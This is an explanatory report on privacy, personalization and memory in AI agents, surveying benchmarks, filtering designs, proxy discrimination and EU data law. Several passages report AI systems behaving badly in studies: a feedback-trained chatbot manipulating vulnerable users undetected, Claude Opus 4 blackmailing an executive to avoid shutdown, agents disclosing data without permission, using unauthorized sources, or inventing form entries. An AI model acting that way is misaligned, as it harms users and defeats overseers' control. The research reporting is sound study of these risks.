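| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

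Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in three of the five models. However, the profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information. Some of the effect didn't depend on personal information. Unrelated conversations with nothing about the student raised the figure by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

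A larger experiment had better controls but used fictional people. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user. They counted agreement as inappropriate only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification, because confirming a correct claim isn't sycophantic.

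Placing the user's one-paragraph profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the increase. A long technical conversation on its own slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. When that conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile added only 3.9 points.

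In these experiments, the profile often distracts the model. Someone's self-image has no bearing on whether they treated a roommate badly, but it helps a model guess which answer they would like. The effect isn't inevitable, since GPT 5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed.

A model can tailor its answers to someone's opinions only if it can infer those opinions. Jain and colleagues had students rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, how closely two models' explanations of political topics matched their own views. Giving a model the student's conversations made no significant difference overall. But when a model could accurately infer the student's politics from them, the ratings were about 0.25 to 0.5 points higher than when it couldn't. It is debatable whether this is a fault. An explanation in familiar terms may be easier to follow, but people who only get explanations that fit their views may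 never come across a good objection to them.

### What memory adds and what it costs

An agent with memory can also bring up facts that don't belong in its answer. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalization. Its 1,700 test questions, based on the conversation histories of 20 users, check whether a model inserts irrelevant personal details, gives nearly the same answer to different questions, or agrees too readily, including with false claims about what the user said before. Adding memory lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%.

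The size of the drop exaggerates the harm, because a model with no personal details can't insert them in the wrong place. GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 99.9 out of 100 on questions unrelated to the user. But it also can't answer a question about last month's conversation, so Hu and colleagues measured recall as well. The table gives both scores for GPT-4o-mini, and higher is better for both.

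| Memory system | Recall of earlier conversations | Avoiding over-personalization |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 83.1 |
| Simple retrieval | 48.7 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 6.1 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 56.8 | 40.5 |
| MEMOS | 77.9 | 41.9 |

MEMOS recalled facts much better than simple retrieval but also over-personalized more. Mem0 recalled facts less well than simple retrieval and still over-personalized more, so better recall can't be the only cause of over-personalization. Part of the cause seems to be that these systems almost always retrieve something, even when the question has no connection to anything the user has discussed. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

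*AlpsBench* (2026) also found that memory helps in some ways but not others. Some memory systems made models noticeably better at accounting for a user's characteristics and preferences. But the models could also rely too much on what they retrieved, mistake hypothetical details for facts about the user, and respond less well to the user's emotions. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for what it calls cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of a person's life appears where it is irrelevant or harmful. For example, a draft of someone's cover letter might mention their divorce.

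Too little personal information also causes problems. An agent that doesn't know its user is in a wheelchair may book a restaurant up a flight of stairs. Jenkins and colleagues point out that when a household shares one agent, general-purpose behavior may not meet each person's needs. People also differ in how much personalization they want. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore has users judge several versions of a response that use memory differently, and trains a reward model on those judgments. This should work better than a fixed rule if users can recognize when a personal detail helped, but they may well prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.

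### Exploiting a person's weaknesses

An agent trained on users' approval may learn that the easiest way to get it differs from person to person. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this early on in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where they trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

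In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most rewarded good advice, but some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit. Each user had a short background description, which called those in the second group gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when that group was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did so in a version where the backgrounds didn't call anyone gullible.

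A simplified calculation shows why the background matters. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit earns a reward of 1 from users who can be manipulated and −1 from everyone else, while honest advice earns 0 from both. If the agent can't tell the users apart, encouraging the habit yields

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96

so it should always give honest advice. If it can tell them apart, it can encourage the 2% and average 0.02. Information about who is vulnerable is therefore worth 0.02 per conversation under the agent's reward, and the agent gets all of that by harming people. In most of the earlier examples, making different situations look the same led to bad decisions, but here it protects the vulnerable users. A reward that penalized harmful advice would protect them too.

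Behavior this selective is hard to detect. When 2% of users were open to manipulation, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original. Someone who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

The study is two years old and had no real users. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behavior emerge in other models, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is small by current standards. Their results show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in products people use.

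Private facts can also give an agent leverage over someone. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a set of experiments from 2025, Claude Opus 4 managed a fictional company's email and, in 96% of runs, used an executive's affair to blackmail him so that he wouldn't shut it down. The researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options, and they knew of no such case outside experiments. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in that test. A longer account of the same work, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), explains that Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios. Its score is therefore weaker evidence than those of later models.

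Newer models still do surprising things with private information in other simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that found signs of fraud on a user's laptop and gave a lawyer information from the laptop without permission. Facts about how an agent is graded or supervised can also be sensitive, because the agent may be able to use them to earn a good score or avoid scrutiny without doing the task properly.

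### Exposure in transit and in storage

Sensitive information can reach other people even if the agent never mentions it. Suppose an agent that works from screenshots is booking a dentist's appointment when a message appears from the user's friend, saying she is pregnant. If the model runs on a remote server, the friend's news is sent there in the next screenshot, and the harness may also save the screenshot in a log. The agent books the appointment correctly, and a test that checks only its messages finds no leak. The user may have agreed to send screenshots to the server, but the friend didn't. Jenkins and colleagues raise consent in such cases as an open question, because an agent can affect people who have never dealt with it.

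*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys research on the ways an agent can expose data besides screenshots. These include the database queries it writes, the results it retrieves, the details it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, and the notes it saves in memory. A search for bankruptcy lawyers, for instance, reveals something about the user to the search service before the agent has answered anything. What an agent saves in one session can also surface in another, even with a different user. The data may already have been exposed by the time someone checks the final answer.

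Failed actions can also leave information behind. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that shares the user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a table, and books somewhere else, while the first restaurant still has the address. Similarly, if a user withdraws permission halfway through a task, a second agent working on part of it may not find out and may keep using the data.

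Some sensitive facts are not recorded in the data but can be inferred from it. Jenkins and colleagues mention a pet-care assistant whose delivery schedule reveals when the house is empty, and an agent that can infer a user's poor eyesight from frequent requests to read messages aloud. A designer who only looks for obviously sensitive fields, such as diagnoses and account numbers, would miss both.

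It is hard to tell how much harm these routes cause in practice. The workshop produced a list of concerns but no measurements, and Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across all these channels under a single privacy policy. The leakage rates from AgentCIBench and AgentDAM cover only what agents wrote or did, so they leave out any data a remote server received during the task.

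Several remedies for forgetting make this exposure worse. Full session logs, saved copies of web pages and files of notes keep information available to the agent and to anyone else who gains access to them. But deleting them can make failures harder to investigate. Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash in such detail only because the car had kept logs. Jenkins and colleagues describe the same conflict in medicine, where an agent that can make catastrophic errors needs an audit trail, but that trail may contain intimate information about patients.

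## How can sensitive information be withheld without losing what the decision needs?

Intimate details can't end up in an agent's logs if they never reach the agent, but a designer who withholds information has to check that the agent can still do its job.

Lahjouji and Colaco describe two ways of balancing privacy against usefulness. A privacy-first system has a fixed limit on disclosure and gives the best answer it can within that limit. A utility-first system has a fixed standard for the answer and discloses as little as it can while meeting that standard. For an agent, the utility-first version is

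minimize inappropriate disclosure, subject to P(task succeeds) ≥ τ

where τ is the success rate the task requires. An agent that orders food for someone with an allergy needs a higher τ than one that suggests films. Without the condition on success, the best filter would be one that sends the agent nothing. Under contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is inappropriate depends on the recipient and the purpose, so a filter has to take the task into account.

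### Withholding a birth date

Suppose an agent is buying a museum ticket for someone born on March 14, 1958. The museum has a discount for visitors aged 65 and over, and the agent's model runs on another company's server.

| Method | What the remote model receives | Can it choose the right ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the date | Nothing | No |
| Replace it with a placeholder | "[birth date]" | No, but it can tell a local program where to enter the date |
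| Generalize to a ten-year band | "60 to 69" | No |
| Generalize to the museum's cutoff | "65 or over" | Yes |
| Compute the answer on the user's device | "Senior ticket" | Yes |
| Check messages before they leave | The full date | Yes, but the check only keeps the date from the museum |

The ten-year band fails because it merges people who need different tickets, which is aliasing that the designer has introduced. A band works only if its edges match the decision's cutoffs, so "65 or over" would fail at a museum where the discount starts at 70.

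Computing the answer locally discloses very little, but someone has to program the museum's rule in advance. A remote agent could also learn the user's exact age by repeatedly asking "Is the user at least n years old?" with different values of n. Seven answers are enough to find any age from 0 to 127, because 2⁷ = 128, so the local program should limit how many questions it answers.

### Filtering a screen before it leaves the device

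On a real screen, sensitive details often appear right beside what the agent needs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, present a filter that runs on the user's device and edits the accessibility tree before a remote model receives it. The page filters described earlier were meant to save tokens, while this one is meant to protect privacy. It works like this:

1. A small neural network receives the tree and the user's task.
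2. It gives each element a sensitivity score from 0 to 10, which doesn't depend on the task, and a necessity score from 0 to 10, which does.
3. If the necessity score is below 1, the filter removes the element.
4. If the necessity score is at least 1 and the sensitivity score is at least 5, the filter replaces the sensitive content with a placeholder but keeps the element's role, such as "text field".
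5. The filter keeps all other elements unchanged.

During training, an error in the necessity score counts more when the element is sensitive and unnecessary. With sensitivity s and necessity n, the weight is

1 + (s/10) · (1 − n/10)

so a mistake about an unneeded login code counts twice as much as the same mistake about an unneeded footer link.

Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to an email from Maya and accept the new meeting time, while a notification on the screen shows a login code. The scores here are illustrative.

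| Element | Sensitivity | Necessity | What the remote model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can we meet at 3 instead?" | 4 | 10 | The full text |
| "Reply" button | 1 | 10 | The button |
| Maya's email address | 7 | 5 | "[email address]" |
| "Your login code is 402913" | 10 | 0 | Nothing |
| "Terms of service" link | 1 | 0 | Nothing |

The agent can still write the reply, and the code stays on the device. But this works only because the email's text has a low sensitivity score. The rubric Yu and colleagues used gives private messages an 8. With that score, the filter would replace Maya's message with a placeholder, and the agent wouldn't know what to answer.

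The same problem arises when the task is to log in, because the code is then both necessary and sensitive. The remote model receives only a placeholder, so it can't enter the real code. A local program could fill in the code after the remote model chooses the field, since the model can choose the field without seeing the code. This wouldn't help with Maya's email, because the model needs the message's content to write a reply.

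Yu and colleagues tested the filter on 662 page-task pairs, using shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages to which they had added made-up codes, passwords and messages. The last column counts only sensitive content that the task didn't need, as a share of what the full page would disclose.

| What the filter sends | Needed elements kept | Needed buttons and fields kept | Unneeded sensitive content sent |
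|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The 20% of elements with the lowest sensitivity | 4.0% | 3.9% | 38.0% |
| The 20% with the highest necessity | 94.5% | 97.3% | 20.3% |
| MINIM's selection | 94.9% | 99.3% | 10.1% |
| Selection with scores from Llama-3.3-70B | 96.6% | 99.6% | 31.2% |

Filtering by sensitivity alone removes almost everything the agent needs, so filtering must also depend on the task. MINIM's advantage over the necessity ranking is harder to interpret because MINIM sent only about 12% of elements, compared with 20% for the ranking. Some of the reduction in leakage probably comes from sending less.

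The filter blocked more than 99.9% of the codes, passwords and chat notifications that the researchers had planted. It did less well on Reddit, where personal details in people's own posts are harder to recognize than a login code. There, 13.5% of the unneeded sensitive content got through, compared with 1.9% on Gmail and 0.9% on the shopping pages.

The formal goal in *MINIM* includes a required level of task success, but the researchers did not measure it, because they never ran an agent on the filtered pages. They checked whether the needed elements were still there, and counted an element as present even if a placeholder had replaced its content. A filter could therefore score perfectly on a login task while hiding the code from an agent that had no other way to enter it.

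Small losses can also add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps depends on one button and the filter keeps each button 99.3% of the time, it keeps all 20 in about 87% of tasks, assuming independent errors. LineRetriever's page filter lowered success on multi-step web tasks in live tests, and a team considering a privacy filter should test it the same way.

### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

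An earlier design, *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), uses two models to protect the user's data from an outside party who tries to talk the agent into revealing it. The first model receives the task and all of the user's data, and selects the fields appropriate for the task. The second talks to the outside party but receives only those fields.

For a restaurant booking, the first model might select the user's name, phone number and peanut allergy. If the restaurant's system then requests the user's medical history, the second model can't disclose it because it has only those three items. The first model selects them before the conversation begins and never receives the restaurant's messages, so the messages can't influence what it selects.

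Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this with made-up user profiles of 26 fields each and eight kinds of task. An ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the information it should have withheld, but a single manipulative question cut this to 45%. An agent that used two models protected 97% under the same attack and was only slightly less useful. These models are old, but the protection doesn't depend on the second model's ability to resist manipulation.

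This approach depends on how well the first model predicts what the task will need. A doctor may reasonably ask about exercise habits that the user's request never mentioned. The agent then asks the user, who can approve sending that one field. If the agent asks too often, it would create the burden of questions discussed earlier, and users might start approving requests without reading them.

### What happens when a vague answer gets a follow-up question

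Generalizing works well when the recipient is a form with fixed options, but a person can ask for more detail. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in 792 scenarios where an agent replies to a message on the user's behalf.

Suppose a user needs Thursday afternoon off for a job interview and doesn't want the supervisor to find out. The agent can leave out the reason, generalize it to "an appointment", or replace it with a false one, such as a dentist visit. In the experiments, a simulated recipient then asked two follow-up questions, and another model read the conversation and guessed the private facts. An exact guess counted as 1 and a guess of the right category as 0.5. The table shows averages for seven models.

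| Reply | Leakage after follow-up | Usefulness (maximum 1) | Rise in exact guesses due to follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.29 | 0.95 | 6.2 points |
| Leave the fact out | 0.16 | 0.82 | 8.3 points |
| Generalize | 0.24 | 0.81 | 11.8 points |
| Give an untrue alternative | 0.22 | 0.94 | 3.9 points |

Generalizing sensitive information lost the most privacy when the recipient asked questions. A vague reply narrows down the possibilities, and the recipient can tell from it that the sender is holding something back. The agents also tended to give answers closer to the truth when the recipient pressed them.

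Xiao and colleagues conclude that untrue alternatives best balance privacy and usefulness, but their combined score multiplies the two without penalizing deception of the recipient. The supervisor in the example would decide based on a false statement, and might stop trusting the user after discovering it. Of the two honest methods, leaving the fact out leaked less and was about as useful. The choice of method mattered far less than the situation, which accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the combined score.

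The agents in this study had the exact fact throughout, so questioning could draw it out. An agent that received only "appointment" from a separate model, as in AirGapAgent, could not reveal the interview because it would not know about it.

### Instructions about what to share

If an agent must have the information, its designer can at least tell it how to decide what to pass on. Goel and Gurevych tried three sets of instructions on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro:

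- Read only the fields that the task directly requires, and leave out the content of neighboring rows.
- Check each item against four criteria, including whether the task needs it and whether it suits the recipient.
- Before writing, name the recipient and list what is appropriate to share with that person.

Without these instructions, the agents leaked in 51.7% of the scenarios they attempted. The instructions lowered this to 19.0%, 15.8% and 16.2% respectively. The agents also completed more tasks. With the instruction to name the recipient, completion rose from 63.2% to 86.3%, perhaps because thinking about what Nora needs helps an agent choose what to include as well as what to leave out.

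An independent filter did much worse. Goel and Gurevych had another model remove private details from each draft without telling it the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2% of all scenarios, but task completion fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter also deleted items the recipient was supposed to get.

Developers can also train models to make these judgments. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, used about 700 synthetic examples to train models to reason about which disclosures suit the context. The models disclosed much less inappropriate information without becoming less useful, and the improvement carried over to a separate test with human labels.

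Neither instructions nor training keeps information off a remote server. Even with the best instructions, information leaked in about one in six of the attempted scenarios. Those scenarios were unusually hard, but it is still safer to withhold something like a login code or a diagnosis if the agent can work without it.

### What an agent may use and what it can reach

Carefully selecting what to tell an agent may achieve little if the agent can get the rest of the information itself. Suppose a user gives an agent three facts for returning a product, and the agent works in a browser logged in to the user's shopping account. The user has authorized only those three facts for this task, but the agent can also open the pages that show the order history and payment details.

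In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a form requires something that no authorized source contains. They ran three browser agents, with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on four kinds of form: job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical intake. All the people and records were fictional.

Agents often fetched the missing item from sources they could access but were not authorized to use. They then submitted other sensitive details, some of them about relatives or travel companions who had no part in the task. The researchers scored disclosure from 0% (no unauthorized information) to 100% (every kind of unauthorized information in the test). Completed forms averaged about 37%.

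Some agents invented the missing item instead. When a job application required an email address that the user hadn't supplied, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made one up in every run. Cheong and colleagues suggest that an email address is easy to fake because its format is predictable, while an order number is harder to guess. Inventing an email address protects the user's privacy, but the employer would be writing to an address that may not exist.

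Withholding a needed fact can therefore expose more information than supplying it would. If a cautious user leaves out an order number, the agent may read the entire order history to find it. Adding the missing item to the user's materials raised the share of runs that completed the task without any unauthorized disclosure from 10.3% to 31.1%. With both complete materials and ordinary forms, the share was 83.3%. In travel bookings, however, several models disclosed more when the materials were complete.

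Explicit rules about which sources to open and which fields to submit helped keep agents within the limits, but they also cut task success from 52.8% to 29.8%. Some of that drop may reflect agents following the rules, because the study counted a run as successful only if every required field was correct. An agent that left the missing field blank, as instructed, therefore failed. In practice, the agent should stop and ask the user for the missing fact, which the setup didn't allow.

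Cheong and colleagues also tried having a separate model, GPT-5.5, check each form just before submission. It compared each completed field with the materials the user had supplied and cleared any optional field containing information that wasn't in them. In this smaller test of three models, the check removed over 96% of unauthorized disclosures, while task success stayed at 65.0%. Unlike the filter that Goel and Gurevych tried, the check used information about what the user had authorized and which fields the form required.

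The check couldn't reduce success in this test because it never changed a required field. Exempting those fields is also its main weakness, because GPT-5.4 sometimes put unauthorized details, such as an employer's name, into a required field about work experience, and the check let them through. The check also runs after the agent has opened the sources, so their contents may already be on the model provider's server. A person who approves the finished form also reviews it too late to prevent this, and the form already seems ready to send.

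A more thorough solution would give the agent access to exactly the information it is authorized to use. The agent could work in a browser profile that isn't logged in to anything, or use a credential that opens only one order. If it needed more, it would have to ask. Cheong and colleagues leave such controls to future work, so the controls' effect on task success is unknown.

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control, which labels each piece of data and applies the same label to anything computed from it. A diagnosis might be labeled "clinic only". If the agent used it to write a summary, the summary would inherit the label, and the software would block the agent from sending it to an employer. This method is hard to apply to a language model because any sentence the model writes could depend on anything in its context. To be safe, a system might have to give every output the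 strictest label in that context.

### When the task needs the sensitive fact

Sometimes filtering doesn't help, because the right action depends on the sensitive fact itself. The designer can then ask what the recipient will do differently because of that fact, and send only the information needed to do it.

An agent choosing a restaurant for someone who uses a wheelchair has to know that the person needs a step-free entrance, but it can look for one without telling any restaurant about a diagnosis. If the person has a peanut allergy, the agent should use the word "allergy" with the restaurant. "No peanuts, please" seems more private, but a kitchen may take it for a dislike and use a pan that has just held peanuts. A doctor who is about to prescribe a drug may need the full list of the patient's medicines.

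The paired tests described earlier can also catch a filter that discloses too much. If two user profiles differ only in an allergy and the agent should act the same way for both, their filtered versions should be identical. The team should test each pair on several tasks, because the allergy matters when the agent orders dinner but not when it renews a library card.

### Why removing a protected trait can hide bias

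Leaving out a protected trait, such as ethnicity, may not prevent discrimination, because other inputs can be proxies that contain much of the same information. In the earlier university example, a model that doesn't receive an applicant's race can still receive their high school, which race affects.

Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and the two groups are equally likely to repay. In the past, loan officers approved 70% of group A and 40% of group B, regardless of where the applicants lived. In group A, 80% live in the north of the city and 20% in the south. In group B, 20% live in the north and 80% in the south.

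The lender trains a model on the officers' decisions and leaves out the group but includes the district. The past approval rates by district are

North: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

South: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

If the model approves everyone whom the officers would probably have approved, it approves all applicants from the north and none from the south, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups grows from 30 points under the loan officers to 60 under the model, even though the model never received data on who belonged to which group.

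Removing the trait also makes the problem harder to find. The lender's records show 500 approvals, all in the north. They would look the same if both groups were spread evenly across the city, in which case the model would have approved half of each group. An auditor can't tell the two situations apart from these records alone, but could quickly compare approval rates if the records included each applicant's group.

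Giving the model each applicant's group wouldn't solve this. A model that copied the officers' decisions would then approve everyone in group A and nobody in group B. A better option is to keep the groups in a separate file that only the auditors can use. They can measure the gap, try a correction such as removing the district, and measure again, all without giving the file to the model that decides on individual loans.

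### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes data minimization a legal duty. Under Article 5, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The word "adequate" means that collecting too little data can also be a problem. If an agent needs to know about a user's allergy to book a meal safely, withholding the allergy doesn't count as data minimization under the GDPR.

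Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* that how much data is necessary depends on the purpose, and that companies often define purposes as broadly as "improving services". They suggest judging necessity by the task the user authorized instead. A company then couldn't justify collecting a login code from a screen when the user had only asked for a reply to an email. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from a request in ordinary language exactly which data the task requires.

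The GDPR has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health, but the lender's auditors need such data to find discrimination. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act originally addressed this problem, and *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) examines that article. The provision covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them.

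The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The change entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of other AI systems and models may now use special categories of data to detect and correct bias, and so may deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Under this rule, a bank could audit a lending model it bought from another company.

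The permission is for exceptional cases, and the processing must be strictly necessary. Article 4a sets these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, can't do the job effectively.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and protects it with strong security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
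- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data wouldn't have been enough.

Europe's data protection authorities had called for a narrow scope and robust safeguards in a joint opinion on January 20, 2026, the National Law Review reports. The ban on access by other parties could greatly affect audits that use language models. For example, a bank would probably violate it by pasting applicants' ethnicities into a model on another company's server.

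Article 4a covers finding and correcting bias, so it doesn't by itself allow a lender to collect ethnicity for deciding individual loans. Sex and age aren't special categories under the GDPR, so an audit that uses them falls under the ordinary rules, including data minimization. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias, but the new permission for everyone else doesn't require them to do so.
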